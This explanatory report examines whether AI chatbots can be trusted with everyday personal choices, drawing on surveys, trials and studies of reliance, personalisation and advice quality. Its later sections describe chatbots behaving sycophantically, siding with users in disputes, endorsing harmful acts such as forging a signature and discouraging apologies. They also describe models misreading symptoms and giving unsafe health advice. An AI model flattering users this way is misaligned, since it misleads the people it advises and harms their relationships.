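# Whether AI can be trusted for everyday personal choices when its limits are disclosed and appeals exist

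## What does it mean to trust AI with an everyday choice?

People now ask AI systems ordinary personal questions, such as what to cook, which phone contract to take, how to word an apology or whether to ask for a pay rise. Most of them use a chatbot such as ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. Each runs on a large language model (LLM), an AI system that learns to produce text by training on very large amounts of it. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) cites an analysis of ChatGPT usage in which more than 70% of conversations concerned matters outside work. In a poll cited in *Beyond "AI Can Make Mistakes"* (Zhou, Tu and colleagues, 2026), 32% of US adults had used a general-purpose chatbot for health information or advice in the past year. Some people go further and let an AI agent, a program that can carry out steps such as booking and paying, buy things for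 them.

AI systems make mistakes, and their providers admit it. One argument for relying on them anyway is that providers disclose the AI's limits and people can challenge bad results. Whether these safeguards are enough depends on several different things that people call "trust".

### Trust, reliance and trustworthiness

Trust here means a person's attitude that the AI will serve them well in a matter where it could fail them. This definition follows *Trust in automation*, Lee and See's older review of how people work with autopilots, navigation systems and factory controllers. Reliance means acting on the AI's advice or letting it act. Trustworthiness is whether the AI and its provider deserve trust, whatever users feel. *Human Trust in AI* (Irlenbusch, 2026), a survey of economic experiments, gives ability, benevolence and integrity as examples of what makes someone trustworthy. For a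 chatbot that recommends phone contracts, ability would mean up-to-date knowledge of tariffs. Benevolence is harder to translate, but probably means that the provider built the chatbot to serve the customer rather than whoever pays for placement.

A person can distrust an AI and still rely on it. In *Do We Know What They Know We Know?*, Pal, Duddu and colleagues (2026) interviewed eight computer science graduate students about explanations of electrical engineering problems, some from people and some from an AI. One student called AI "terrible at math" but still used it: "If I am stuck at 2 AM, AI is my only option." Another knew that it made things up but relied on it more than seemed wise, because nobody would see the questions and judge. The students thought their teaching assistants were knowledgeable but avoided asking them for fear of looking incompetent. Eight interviews about coursework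 cannot establish how common it is to rely on a distrusted AI, but they show that it happens, and it could plausibly happen at home too. Someone who argues with a partner at midnight may think a chatbot is a poor judge of relationships and still send the message it drafts, because the friends who would give better advice are asleep.

Lee and See allowed for such gaps because, in their account, trust guides reliance but doesn't fully determine it. Time and effort also matter. Their examples were operators who trusted a machine but had no time to switch it on, or found that doing so took more effort than it saved. Chatbots make the opposite gap, reliance without trust, more likely, because asking takes seconds and doubt alone may not stop anyone. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Trust* reports Richard Holton's view that to rely on something is to plan around its happening, which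 a person can do while doubting that it will. People rely on alarm clocks in this way, and when the clock breaks they feel disappointed, not betrayed. There is still dispute about whether anyone can trust an AI in the fuller sense that makes betrayal possible. *Healthy Distrust in AI systems* (2025) finds broad consensus that people rely on artefacts, but no consensus that they trust them. The thinner sense of trust is enough for most of what follows.

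People's attitudes towards a chatbot can differ from their behaviour, which matters when interpreting evidence about trust. A warning that makes people say they trust a chatbot less may or may not change whether they follow its recommendations. Heavy use doesn't prove that people trust a chatbot, let alone that it is trustworthy.

What a user needs is appropriate reliance: following the AI when it is right and one's own judgement when it is not. Overreliance is following the AI when its advice is wrong or no better than what the person would have decided alone. Underreliance is rejecting advice that would have helped. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 experiments on the subject, and they insist that a high success rate does not settle the matter. Take an AI that is right nine times in ten and a person who follows it all ten times. That person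 does well on average and has distinguished nothing, so the tenth case catches them out. (How researchers measure appropriate reliance comes up with the evidence on warnings.)

Private life raises two problems that laboratory tasks mostly avoid. First, a message to a partner has no single correct answer, so "right" often means only that the person thinks it is better than what they would have written. Second, turning down good advice is not always a mistake. Irlenbusch notes that resistance to AI can express a principle, such as the wish to run one's own life. In the survey by Wheeler and colleagues, people who worried that automation would make an activity less fulfilling wanted less of it automated. Someone who prefers to write their own apology, even a clumsier one, is therefore not wrong to rely less on AI.

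Calibration is the match between how far a person trusts an AI, or how sure the AI sounds, and how often it is right. It has to be judged task by task. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes trust as usually a three-part relation, in which A trusts B to do X. A cook may have good grounds for trusting a chatbot's advice on soup and none for trusting its advice on a two-year contract, so the question "do you trust AI?" has no useful answer unless it names a task.

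### Who makes the choice

AI can be involved in a personal choice in three ways, as the phone contract example shows. It can give advice, as when a chatbot compares tariffs and recommends one, and the customer signs. It can carry out a delegated choice for the customer, as when an agent is told to find something cheaper, picks a contract and signs up. Or an institution can use it to make a decision about a person, as when the phone company's software turns down the customer's application. The automated hiring and lending tools that Irlenbusch's survey covers belong to this third category.

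This report is about AI advice and choices delegated to AI. It uses evidence about institutional decisions only as an analogy, which is imperfect because an institution that refuses an application can usually review its own decision. When a person signs something on a chatbot's advice, the decision is theirs, and it is much less clear who should review it.

Trusting AI with an everyday choice still usually means taking its advice. In *Agentic AI and consumers* (2026), the Competition and Markets Authority (CMA), the UK's competition and consumer regulator, observed that most consumer AI had so far been a tool that supports decisions and leaves the user to act, but that agents could change this. The Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF), a joint body of the CMA and three other UK regulators, makes the same distinction in *The Future of Agentic AI* between systems that respond to queries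 and systems that act on a user's behalf.

Wheeler and colleagues asked 289 US adults, all with some experience of AI, to imagine agents doing tasks from nine areas of life, from recipe searches to help with emotional distress. Respondents were more willing to delegate travel and communication than physical health, mental health and professional matters. When answering in their own words, they often wanted the AI to do much of the work and the person to keep the final say. The scenarios were imagined, and people may behave differently once an agent is saving them time.

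Keeping the final say may also give people less control than it seems to. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) divides AI help into consulting, drafting and acting, and cites earlier research in which AI suggestions influenced what people wrote, and the opinions they expressed, even when they approved the text themselves. Someone who sends a partner an AI-drafted apology has approved the words but might never have chosen them. Drafting therefore falls somewhere between advice and delegation, which differ in practice in how much checking happens before anything takes effect. People can pause to consider advice before acting on it, but an agent may need only a tap on "approve", or no approval at all. Their protection then depends almost entirely on what they can find out and undo afterwards.

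### What makes a choice "everyday"

An everyday choice is one in a person's own life where a single bad outcome does little or moderate harm, the person can usually undo it or make up for it, and trouble tends to show within days or weeks. These criteria are all matters of degree. They are a better guide than subject matter, because "food" covers both tonight's pasta and a meal for a child with a nut allergy.

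A recipe fits easily. If the chatbot gets the salt wrong, the cook knows by dinner time, loses some ingredients and makes toast.

The phone contract fits less well. A tariff that costs £8 a month more than necessary adds up to £192 over two years, which is annoying but bearable for most people. The customer may be able to cancel early on, but may face a fee later. A wrong charge shows on the first bill, but the customer may discover a poor deal late or never, because they don't see the better contract that the AI left out.

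A message to a partner costs no money, and the sender can follow it with another, but the partner cannot unread the first. A badly judged sentence may start a row within a minute or slowly make the relationship more distant over months, and in the slow case neither of them is likely to trace the trouble back to a chatbot. Whether such a message counts as everyday depends on its content, so an apology for being late counts but an ultimatum about the relationship does not.

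Quitting a job is too consequential to count as an everyday choice. *HumanAgencyBench* (2025), a set of tests of how well AI assistants support users' control over their own lives, assumes that people should not rely on current LLMs to make such a decision in one brief exchange. In early trials the models consistently declined to decide, so the researchers added reasons for the model to take over, such as the user's stress. The limit is an assumption, not a finding, but it is sensible. Deciding how to ask for a pay rise still counts as an everyday choice.

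Small choices repeated daily can add up, so calling them "low stakes" is misleading. Suppose a shopping assistant steers someone to groceries that cost 50 pence more than they need to, five times a week. That comes to £130 a year, more than the bad phone contract. Yet no single purchase looks like an error, and nobody complains about 50 pence. Slight influences on how a person writes to their partner could add up in the same way, and no bill would show the total.

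### The safeguards and the claim

Disclosure can be general or specific. A general warning is a fixed notice attached to every answer, such as "AI can make mistakes." Zhou and colleagues used that warning as the baseline in their experiment because ChatGPT and Gemini display similar notices. A specific disclosure states what is uncertain, missing or biased in one answer, such as "These prices are from March, and two networks are not included." The experiment also tested cards that explained the risks of asking LLMs about health. These were much more detailed than a general warning, but they were not specific disclosures because they described a kind of use and would be the same whether the next answer was sound or dangerous.

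An appeal is a request for review by someone with the power to change an outcome. Redress is the repair of a bad outcome by refund, reversal or compensation. Either can happen without the other, as when an appeal ends with only an apology or a shop refunds a purchase without any review. It also matters whose AI went wrong. The CMA's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) warns businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. That helps a customer misled by the phone company's agent, but it does not obviously help one whose own chatbot recommended a lawful but mediocre contract.

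The claim that disclosure and appeals make everyday reliance safe enough can now be set out as a chain of four conditions:

1. The advice is usually good.
2. Disclosure helps the person tell good advice from bad.
3. The person notices the errors that get through.
4. Someone can repair the errors that the person notices.

Good advice and useful disclosure limit how many errors people act on. Noticing and repair limit what those errors cost.

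A hypothetical example shows how disclosure and appeals work together. An AI makes 100 recommendations to someone in a year, and ten are bad. Because the AI's limits are disclosed, the person spots four of the bad recommendations but follows the other six. They later notice three of those mistakes and get two corrected, which leaves four uncorrected. Even a perfect appeals process would leave three, because people can't appeal errors they haven't noticed.

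A person can avoid bad recommendations without meeting the condition that they "tell good advice from bad." Suppose they avoided those four bad recommendations by turning down 40 of the 100. They would also have rejected 36 good ones, and rejecting 40 at random would on average have worked just as well. A warning that only makes people warier can cut errors in this way without helping them judge the advice. The condition is even harder to meet with health advice. Zhou and colleagues point out that people often lack the medical knowledge to check an answer, so the real decision may be whether to ask an LLM at all.

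Users may not notice when an automated system fails. Lee and See describe how the crew of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* let it drift off course for 24 hours after its automated navigation failed, until it ran aground. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 cases in recorded chatbot conversations where a user replied to a claim or recommendation that could be checked. In 28.7% of them, the user asked for support or disputed the answer. In the rest, the user continued without doing either. The share of cases where users continued is not a rate of missed errors, because the labels do not show which answers were wrong, and a user who checked a website without mentioning it would often be counted as having continued. The answers gave users little to check them with. About 32% invoked research, experts or some other outside authority, but only 1.33% contained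 a written-out web address.

How much each condition matters depends on the choice. Advice about a recipe can be fairly unreliable, since the cook finds out the same evening and loses little. With a phone contract, it matters a lot that customers notice a poor deal, because otherwise they won't use their right to cancel. Trusting advice on a message to a partner depends almost entirely on the advice being good and the sender being able to tell, because no provider can take back what the partner has already read.

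## Do people follow AI's personal advice, and are they better off?

Most people who get personal advice from chatbots say they follow it, but it is much less clear that they are better off for doing so. If they ignored it, bad advice would do little harm, and warnings and appeals would hardly matter.

### How many people ask

Pew Research Center's *Americans and AI 2026* (2026) surveyed 5,119 US adults in February. Of these, 49% said they used AI chatbots and 24% said they used them every day. In 2024, 33% said they used chatbots, though the question was worded differently. In the 2026 survey, a fifth of all adults used chatbots for medical advice, a fifth for diet and fitness information, and a tenth for emotional support or advice.

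Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge*, which covers a July 2026 survey of 5,154 US adults, reports higher figures: 72% had used at least one major AI tool, and 68% used AI for personal purposes. Part of the difference probably comes from the questions, since asking whether people have ever tried a tool is different from asking whether they use it. The Rutgers sample also came from an online market research panel, whose members may be more comfortable with technology than most people. The two surveys nearly agree on daily use, at 24% and 27%.

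Surveys depend on what people remember and what they count as advice. Message logs avoid both problems but have others. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham and colleagues, 2025) used software to sort messages from about 1.1 million conversations by topic, without any person reading them. Several of the researchers work for OpenAI, which makes ChatGPT. The share of messages unrelated to work rose from 53% to 73% in the year to June 2025. About 29% of all messages sought what the researchers call practical guidance, such as a workout plan or help with homework. General how-to advice made up 8.5% of messages, and relationships and personal reflection only 1.9%.

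That last figure, 1.9%, would be roughly 50 million messages a day, since users were sending about 2.6 billion a day by then. It may be too low, because the researchers left out deleted conversations and users who had opted out of having their messages used for training, and people may be more likely to do either when the subject is private. None of the categories corresponds to advice on a personal choice. A question about phone contracts could count as shopping or as how-to advice, so the logs don't show how often people ask for such advice overall.

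More recent data suggest that personal use has lasted. According to OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (2026), more than a billion people now use ChatGPT, and outside work they still mostly ask for information and advice instead of having it produce something. A separate study with the same main title as Chatterji's, *How People Use ChatGPT* (2026), found that personal use dominated in conversations from India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The share of conversations in which people mainly expressed views or feelings had grown to about a fifth, while the share in which they handed over tasks had not grown.

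It is harder to find out how often a given person asks for advice. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* asked the 121 people in one of its samples, and 45% said they consulted a chatbot about personal decisions or dilemmas at least a few times a week, while 12% never did. Most of the sample were frequent users (87% used chatbots for some purpose at least a few times a week), so the 45% figure can't be applied to the general public.

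### Why distrust doesn't keep people away

Many US adults say they distrust AI. The polling company YouGov found in December 2025 that 35% of US adults used AI tools at least weekly, but only 5% trusted AI "a lot" to make recommendations or provide information. Another 26% trusted it "somewhat", and 41% distrusted it. Fewer would trust an AI system to make a decision or take an action (18%), and 53% would not. When asked what they would never trust AI to do, 68% picked acting on their behalf without their reviewing each action. Wheeler and colleagues similarly heard from people who wanted to keep the final say.

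National totals can't show whether the same people both distrust and use AI. In YouGov's poll, 30% had not used AI in the past year, and these non-users may account for much of the distrust. The Rutgers survey provides more direct evidence, because 48% of daily users said they were worried about AI. Age patterns also suggest an overlap. In Pew Research Center's survey, 57% of adults under 50 used ChatGPT, about twice the share among older people, yet adults under 30 were the most likely to expect AI to harm society.

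Some of this tension is only apparent, because general polls don't measure trust in AI for specific tasks. Someone who fears what AI will do to jobs or privacy may still trust its cooking tips, so a low trust score is poor evidence that that person will be careful with a particular answer.

Frequent use doesn't seem to make people much better informed about AI either. Among daily users in the Rutgers survey, 82% said they understood the basics of how AI works. But when asked whether 12 statements about AI were accurate, they got 49% right on average, compared with 48% for all respondents. Guessing would score about the same if the only options were "accurate" and "inaccurate." People who overestimate how well they understand chatbots may also overestimate how well they can judge a chatbot's advice, though these are different skills.

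### How many follow the advice

The best evidence on what people do with AI's personal advice comes from a randomised trial, *People readily follow personal advice from AI* (Luettgau, Cheung and colleagues, 2025). Most of the team work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI. They recruited 2,302 adults who broadly matched the UK population. In July 2025, each participant chose health, careers or relationships as a subject, answered 16 questions about it, and then talked for 20 minutes with GPT-4o, one of the most widely used models at the time.

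The researchers randomly assigned participants to nine groups. Participants in eight groups discussed a problem from their chosen subject with GPT-4o, which received a different combination of instructions for each group. The instructions either stressed safety or kept it to a minimum, asked for either concrete steps or general advice, and either included or left out the participant's personal details and survey answers. The ninth group, the control, talked to GPT-4o about hobbies and interests. About 95% of participants came back two to three weeks later and said whether they had followed the advice.

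In the eight advice groups, 75.6% said they had. In the control group 59.5% did.

The control group also received advice from GPT-4o, but about hobbies, so the gap of 16 percentage points compares how often people followed advice on a personal problem with how often they followed advice on something like gardening. Every group received advice, so the trial can't show how many people would have done the same thing anyway. Someone who already planned to see a doctor, and was told to by GPT-4o, counts as having followed its advice. Still, participants were somewhat more likely to follow advice they had rated as surprising, which suggests they weren't only doing what they had already planned.

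Of the three features the researchers varied, only personal details reliably affected whether people followed the advice, raising the rate from 73.6% to 77.7%. The effect is small, but a commercial chatbot that remembers months of conversation has far more personal information to use than one set of survey answers provides.

People also followed advice on serious matters. The rate was lowest, at 62%, for problems of "very high" severity. The researchers also used software to rate how consequential, hard to reverse and time-consuming the advice was. These ratings had no reliable relation to whether people followed the advice, and the rate stayed above 60% for high-stakes advice. Luettgau and colleagues conclude that people don't adjust their reliance to what is at risk.

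High stakes alone are not a reason to reject advice, so that conclusion needs care. If someone describes chest pain and the chatbot tells them to get help at once, they should do it. The trial did not measure how good each piece of advice was for the person who received it, so we can't tell how much of the 75.6% following rate was appropriate reliance and how much was overreliance.

The researchers told every participant that the advice came from an LLM and that they should treat it with caution. Most people followed it anyway. The trial can't show whether more people would have followed the advice without the caution, because every participant received it.

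Participants also reported for themselves whether they had followed the advice, and nobody checked. Some may have misremembered, or said yes because it seemed the right answer to give a researcher. They were also paid to spend 20 minutes on one problem, which is more deliberate than most people's quick chats with a chatbot. It is hard to tell whether this raised or lowered the figure. A long conversation may produce advice that fits better, but someone who asks a quick question in the middle of a dilemma may act on the answer immediately.

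### Whether it did them any good

The team measured well-being by combining ten questionnaires, on topics such as mood, anxiety, sleep and social life, into a single score. Right after the conversation, people who had discussed a personal problem scored slightly lower than people who had discussed a hobby. The difference had disappeared two to three weeks later. When the researchers asked whether the advice people had followed had made them feel better, the advice groups' answers did not differ from the control group's.

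People who followed the advice did report more improvement than people who didn't, scoring about one point higher on a five-point scale when asked whether it had helped. But the same was true of people who followed advice about hobbies. Acting on any suggestion may make people feel a little better, or people who feel ready to change something may be more likely both to follow advice and to feel better later. The trial can't separate these explanations because the researchers couldn't randomly assign people to follow the advice.

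Participants whose chatbot had their personal details also felt slightly better at follow-up than those whose chatbot did not, but no better than the hobby group. About 6–8% of people in every group, including the hobby group, got noticeably worse on short questionnaires for depression or anxiety, so there is no sign that the personal advice caused the decline.

In this trial, advice on a problem did no more for people than pleasant conversation about hobbies with the same chatbot. That result doesn't show how the chatbot's advice compares with a friend's, or with no conversation at all.

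Well-being is also an incomplete measure of whether advice was good. Someone who moves to a cheaper phone contract saves a few pounds a month but probably feels no different. Someone who asks for a pay rise and gets it months later would show no gain at a three-week follow-up. And someone who sends a message that ends an argument may feel relieved for weeks, even if they conceded something they shouldn't have. The trial therefore doesn't show whether people made better decisions, but it does undermine the idea that advice must be helping if many people follow it.

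In a Pew Research Center survey, only 8% of US adults said chatbots helped their happiness and 5% said chatbots hurt it, while 36% used chatbots and saw no effect. For relationships, 6% reported help and 7% reported harm. But far more people reported help than harm for productivity and being well informed.

### How often the advice was dangerous

Luettgau and colleagues also looked for harmful advice. They had clinicians, career coaches and relationship counsellors rate sample answers, then trained a smaller AI model on those ratings to check each GPT-4o message before the participant saw it. The system replaced any message the smaller model flagged. On later review, the researchers judged that 0.09% of GPT-4o's messages were potentially harmful. Without the check, 22 of the 2,302 participants (0.96%) would have seen at least one.

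These low rates are evidence against the view that chatbots routinely give dangerous advice on ordinary problems. But they probably leave out some harmful messages, because the researchers reviewed only those that the checker had flagged. The professionals' original ratings also showed only slight to fair agreement, which suggests that even experts find it hard to separate harmful personal advice from acceptable advice. And a dull or mistaken suggestion about a job application would not be bad enough to count as harmful.

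A small risk per conversation can add up. If someone had one such conversation a week, each with an independent 0.96% chance of containing a potentially harmful message, their chance of seeing at least one in a year would be about 39%. The risks are unlikely to be independent, because some people bring much riskier problems than others, so the chance may be lower for most users and much higher for a few. The trial found no measurable harm to participants, but its filter kept the chatbot's worst messages from reaching them, and everyday users can't assume they have that protection. Telling GPT-4o to be safe was not a substitute for the filter, because it did not reliably reduce the number of harmful messages.

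### Asking for a verdict

Participants in the trial were given a problem to discuss, then asked what they did afterwards. Researchers can also study reliance by looking at what people ask AI for. In *LLMs as Oracles*, Cheng, Lam and colleagues (2026) distinguish requests that hand a personal judgement to the AI, which they call using the LLM as an oracle, from requests that use it to support the person's own thinking. Their typology covers four tasks, shown here with invented examples.

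| Task | Oracle request | Non-oracle request |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding oneself or others | Interpreter: "Is she angry with me?" | Contextualizer: "What might she have meant?" |
| Judging what is right | Evaluator: "Was it selfish to cancel?" | Deliberator: "How might each of us see it?" |
| Choosing what to do | Decision-maker: "Which contract should I take?" | Strategist: "What are my options?" |
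| Writing | Ghost-writer: "Write my apology." | Editor: "Make my apology shorter." |

The researchers used an LLM to sort prompts into these roles, and it agreed with human annotators more than 70% of the time. They first applied it to two public collections: about 60,000 ChatGPT prompts from WildChat, dated February 2023 to May 2024, and 8,526 prompts and responses from ThoughtTrace, collected in 2026. When people wanted to understand someone or judge a situation, more than 90% of their requests were of the oracle kind, such as asking what a text message means rather than how it might be read in several ways. When people were choosing what to do, a little under half of their requests were of this kind.

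Over time, interpreter and evaluator requests made up a larger share of personal questions in WildChat, and strategist requests made up a smaller share. When the researchers measured each type as a share of all prompts, including impersonal ones, only the rise in interpreter requests remained. ThoughtTrace covers a single period and can't show a trend, so the evidence for the years after May 2024 comes from the researchers' other source, people's own chat histories.

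Researchers built a tool that let people upload their ChatGPT or Claude histories and share only the labels. Fifty-two US adults used it on histories containing 140,834 messages sent between December 2022 and August 2026. The share of oracle requests rose steadily, with a correlation of 0.80 between the share and the quarter. A correlation that high means the rise was regular, not necessarily large. The group was also unusual, because the researchers had selected people who already used chatbots regularly for personal matters, and only 52 of the 139 who qualified finished the study.

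Before seeing the results, only 12 of the 52 participants correctly named the role they used most. As a group, they ranked decision-maker fourth and deliberator second, but decision-maker was the most common role and deliberator the second least common. One participant wrote, "I knew I used it a lot, but not 66% of the time!" After seeing the results, 23 said they used AI more than they would like, 25 said the amount was about right and 4 wanted to use it more. The tool labelled the oracle requests "Tell me what to think or do", and this unflattering label may have prompted some of the regret.

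This matters for any safeguard that relies on users to monitor their own use. People who believe they mostly ask for perspectives have little reason to think a warning about overreliance applies to them. The finding also makes self-reports, such as those in the UK trial, slightly less reliable, although people can more easily remember whether they followed a piece of advice last week than classify four years of messages.

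People who ask for a verdict may not follow it. People ask a friend "What should I do?" and then argue with the answer, and some participants may have used the chatbot that way. Cheng and colleagues compare their oracles with coin tosses, which can help because a person's reaction to the result reveals what they wanted. They worry that an LLM's confident, specific and personal answer leaves less room for that reaction. This is plausible, but the study measured how people asked and did not track what they did afterwards.

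The researchers tested whether people make more oracle requests to AI than to other people. They had 520 participants discuss a decision they were unsure about, either with an AI or with what they believed was another person. Oracle requests made up 20.0% of messages in the AI group and 11.1% in the other group. The supposed person was really an LLM, so its style of reply may explain some of the gap. In data from an earlier three-week study, people made more oracle requests when their chatbot consistently agreed with them, or consistently challenged them, than when it did neither.

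Users may not prefer a chatbot that leaves more of the thinking to them. When the team showed 200 people pairs of answers, they preferred the oracle-like answers, but they chose the other answers when asked which would better help them develop their own interpretation. A provider that follows users' immediate preferences would then build a chatbot that pleases people by deciding for them.

### What repetition and personalisation change

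In *Tailored to you*, Akbulut, Breuch and colleagues at Google DeepMind (2026) studied repeated use by having 992 people discuss relationship topics with an AI for 15–20 minutes a day over five days. One group's chatbot had no information about them, a second group's received summaries of their earlier conversations, and a third group's received a profile based on a long survey they had filled in beforehand.

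Participants became more willing over time to accept and act on the advice, whichever chatbot they used. They also came to see the chatbot as more competent and useful. Five days is a short time to find out whether relationship advice works, so these changes probably owe more to growing familiarity than to the advice's results.

After the first session, both personalised groups were less willing to take the advice than the group with the impersonal chatbot. This seems to contradict the UK trial, where using personal details made people more likely to follow advice. But that trial measured what people reported doing weeks later, while this study measured willingness just after a conversation. The first-day result is also harder to interpret because the memory group's chatbot had nothing to remember yet. Its instructions to personalise may have made its advice less welcome. The gap narrowed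 over the week, especially for the survey group. On this evidence, personalisation has a modest effect on whether people follow advice, and that effect depends on how the provider personalises.

The team also tested for overreliance with a more artificial task, in which the AI suggested unusual uses for a household object, some of them impossible. Participants believed that their bonus depended on submitting plausible uses. Those who had spent the week with a personalised chatbot accepted no more impossible suggestions than the other participants. This is mildly reassuring, but it is easier to recognise an impossible use for an object than to predict what a partner won't forgive.

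After the five days, participants were more comfortable asking the chatbot for advice than asking a friend, an acquaintance or an expert. Comfort with asking people had fallen since the start of the week in the group with the impersonal chatbot and the group whose chatbot remembered them. In the survey group, comfort with asking friends and experts held steady. Everyone in the study talked to an AI, so Akbulut and colleagues can't rule out that five days of thinking about difficult relationships contributed to the fall. If the chatbot did cause it, people would lose useful advice as well as company, because a friend who knows both partners may be the only one able to warn that a drafted message will go down badly.

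## How good is AI advice on everyday matters?

No single accuracy figure can describe AI advice, because people ask chatbots different kinds of questions. Someone choosing a phone contract might ask for a fact, such as the fee for cancelling early, which they can check in the contract. They might ask for a forecast, such as whether they will use 50 gigabytes a month, or about a matter of taste, such as which colour of phone to get. They might also ask about a conflict with another person, such as whether they were wrong to move their partner to a cheaper plan without mentioning it, and in that case the chatbot has only the user's account.

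The test of good advice depends on the kind of question. A factual answer is good if it is correct and up to date. A forecast is harder to judge, because one outcome proves little and nobody sees how the other choice would have turned out. Luettgau and colleagues followed up after two to three weeks, which was too soon to settle many such questions.

Advice on matters of taste can be judged only by whether it suits the person who asked. People also disagree about how an adviser should behave. Kumar, Chahal and colleagues asked 148 students what sort of chatbot they would want for a personal problem (*When AI Gives Advice*, 2026). Those who trusted AI more leaned towards a warm "friend", while those who trusted it less preferred an ordinary chatbot. Only a minority at any level of trust wanted a structured "coach".

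### Conflicts with other people

Chatbots tend to side with the user. This is a form of sycophancy, an AI's tendency to agree with or flatter users at the expense of accuracy or good advice. *Sycophantic AI decreases prosocial intentions and promotes dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, *Science*, 2026) measured sycophancy in 11 models, including GPT-4o and versions of Claude, Gemini, Llama 3, Qwen, DeepSeek and Mistral.

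The researchers gave the models three sets of prompts, then used an LLM to label whether each answer explicitly endorsed what the user had done or planned to do. The first set contained 3,027 ordinary requests for advice. The human answers used for comparison came from top-voted Reddit replies and professional advice columnists, according to a preprint with the same title (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025). The second set contained 2,000 posts from r/AmITheAsshole, a Reddit forum where people describe a dispute and readers vote on who was in the wrong. The researchers chose only posts where readers had ruled against the poster. The third set contained 6,560 statements about harmful or dishonest acts, such as pasting a former supervisor's signature onto a piece of work.

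The headline result, that the models affirmed users' actions 49% more often than people did, is easy to misread. On ordinary requests, people endorsed the action 39% of the time, and the models averaged 48% above that. If this means 48 percentage points, the models endorsed the action about 87% of the time; if it means a relative increase, they did so about 58% of the time. The first reading seems more likely because the paper labels each model with its difference from the 39% baseline. The headline 49% is also about the average of 48% and the models' endorsement rates on the other two sets, 51% and 47%.

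For two of the sets, the rate also leaves out answers that took no side. A typical model took a side in only about 885 of its 3,027 answers to ordinary requests and about 1,432 of its 6,560 answers about harmful acts. The 47% endorsement rate for harmful acts covers only those 1,432 answers, so a typical model explicitly endorsed roughly one in ten of the acts. That is still a lot when the acts include forging a signature, and a neutral answer can also imply approval.

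The forum posts are also weak evidence of sycophancy because readers had ruled against every poster. A model that disagreed with the readers could only err in the poster's favour, and a coin toss would have cleared the poster half the time. The 51% result shows that the models were bad at recognising when a user was at fault, but not, by itself, that sycophancy was the reason. The ordinary requests are better evidence because the human answers to them sometimes favoured the user and sometimes didn't, while the models' answers leaned towards the user.

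Three experiments with 2,405 US participants tested how such answers affect people. In two of them, participants imagined being the person Reddit readers had ruled against in a dispute, and read a reply that either backed or criticised them. In the third, 800 people discussed a conflict from their own lives with a chatbot for eight turns. The researchers set up one version of the chatbot to endorse users about as often as leading commercial models do, and another to be less agreeable.

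People who got backing became more certain that they were right. On a seven-point scale, the difference was 1.5 to 2 points in the imagined disputes and about 1 point in people's own conflicts. They were also less willing to apologise or otherwise put things right, by 1 to 1.5 points in the imagined disputes and half a point in the real ones. When participants wrote to the other person, 75% of those who had read criticism apologised or admitted fault, compared with 50% of those who had got backing.

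The effect was smallest in people's own conflicts, which are the ones that matter, but that effect came from a single conversation. The experiments had no neutral group, because people tended to take neutral answers as approval. It is therefore unclear how much backing hardened people's positions and how much criticism softened them. Nobody judged who was at fault in the real conflicts, so some participants may have been right not to apologise.

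People did not seem to notice the sycophancy. They rated the sycophantic answers 9–15% higher for quality and often described the sycophantic chatbots as "objective" or "fair". This suggests that people can't reliably judge advice on a quarrel by how balanced it sounds. In one experiment, the researchers told half the participants that the reply came from a person and the other half that it came from an AI. People trusted the reply less when they thought it came from an AI, but its support swayed them just as much.

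### Advice on habits, compared with Reddit

LLMs look better when the problem is the user's own habits. Kumar and colleagues took 50 posts from r/getdisciplined, a Reddit forum about self-discipline, and collected four answers to each: the top-voted comment, another highly rated comment, and replies from GPT-4o and GPT-5. They asked 161 people to judge the answers without knowing their source. The researchers call these raters experts because they said they worked in jobs that involve giving advice, such as teaching, counselling or human resources, but concede that the term is generous.

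The raters preferred both LLMs' answers even to the top-voted comments, although they flagged the LLM answers as AI-generated far more often than the human ones. The gap widened when they ranked the answers by how much good each would do over several months. GPT-4o also beat the top comments on 20 posts from November 2025, which were too recent to be in its training data, but the raters for those posts were three of the researchers.

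Length may be part of the appeal. In a second experiment, the researchers had an LLM improve 25 of the top-voted comments in two ways. When the LLM worked alone, the comments grew from an average of 113 words to 317, and new raters ranked them the best overall of the four kinds of edited answer they saw. When it had to follow the earlier raters' suggestions, the comments stayed at about 120 words and ranked last. Length wasn't the only difference, but a long, well-organised answer can look more useful than it is. Nobody in either experiment tried the advice, so even the ranking by long-term benefit is a prediction.

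These results are compatible with the sycophancy study. Someone who can't get out of bed on time is usually the person most affected, and the raters had no stake in the answer. In a quarrel, the other person has a side that the chatbot hasn't heard, and the user has a reason to like an answer that ignores it. Cheng and colleagues found that sycophantic answers were less likely to mention the other person. A chatbot could therefore give better advice than Reddit on getting up earlier but worse advice on whether to apologise for being late.

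### How a good model can leave its user no better off

Health questions often have a right answer, but the chatbot can find it only if the user supplies the relevant facts. Bean, Payne and colleagues, in *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, tested this with 1,298 UK adults between August and October 2024. Three doctors wrote ten scenarios, such as a student who suddenly gets a very bad headache at the cinema, and agreed on the right course of action for each, on a five-step scale from self-care to calling an ambulance. Four other doctors listed the conditions that could explain each case.

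Participants responded to a scenario as though it were happening to them at home. Some used GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+. A control group used whatever they normally would, mostly internet search or their own knowledge.

| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right course of action |
|---|---|---|
| LLMs alone, given the full scenario | 94.9% | 56.3% |
| People using the same LLMs | under 34.5% | under 44.2% |

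People using an LLM chose the right course of action no more often than the control group, and the control group's odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times higher.

Information was lost at two points, the first when users described their symptoms to the model. The models mentioned a relevant condition in 66–73% of conversations, compared with 95% when they were given the full scenario. Of the 30 conversations the researchers read closely, 16 began with only part of the necessary information, and in seven of those the user added more symptoms later. Patients also leave things out with doctors because they don't know which symptoms matter, but doctors learn to ask about the missing details.

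The models also misread what people did tell them. One focused on the words "Saudi Arabia", which had little to do with the problem. Another recommended calling a partial US phone number and the Australian emergency number in the same conversation. Two people described a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar words. One was correctly told to seek emergency care, and the other was told to lie down in a dark room.

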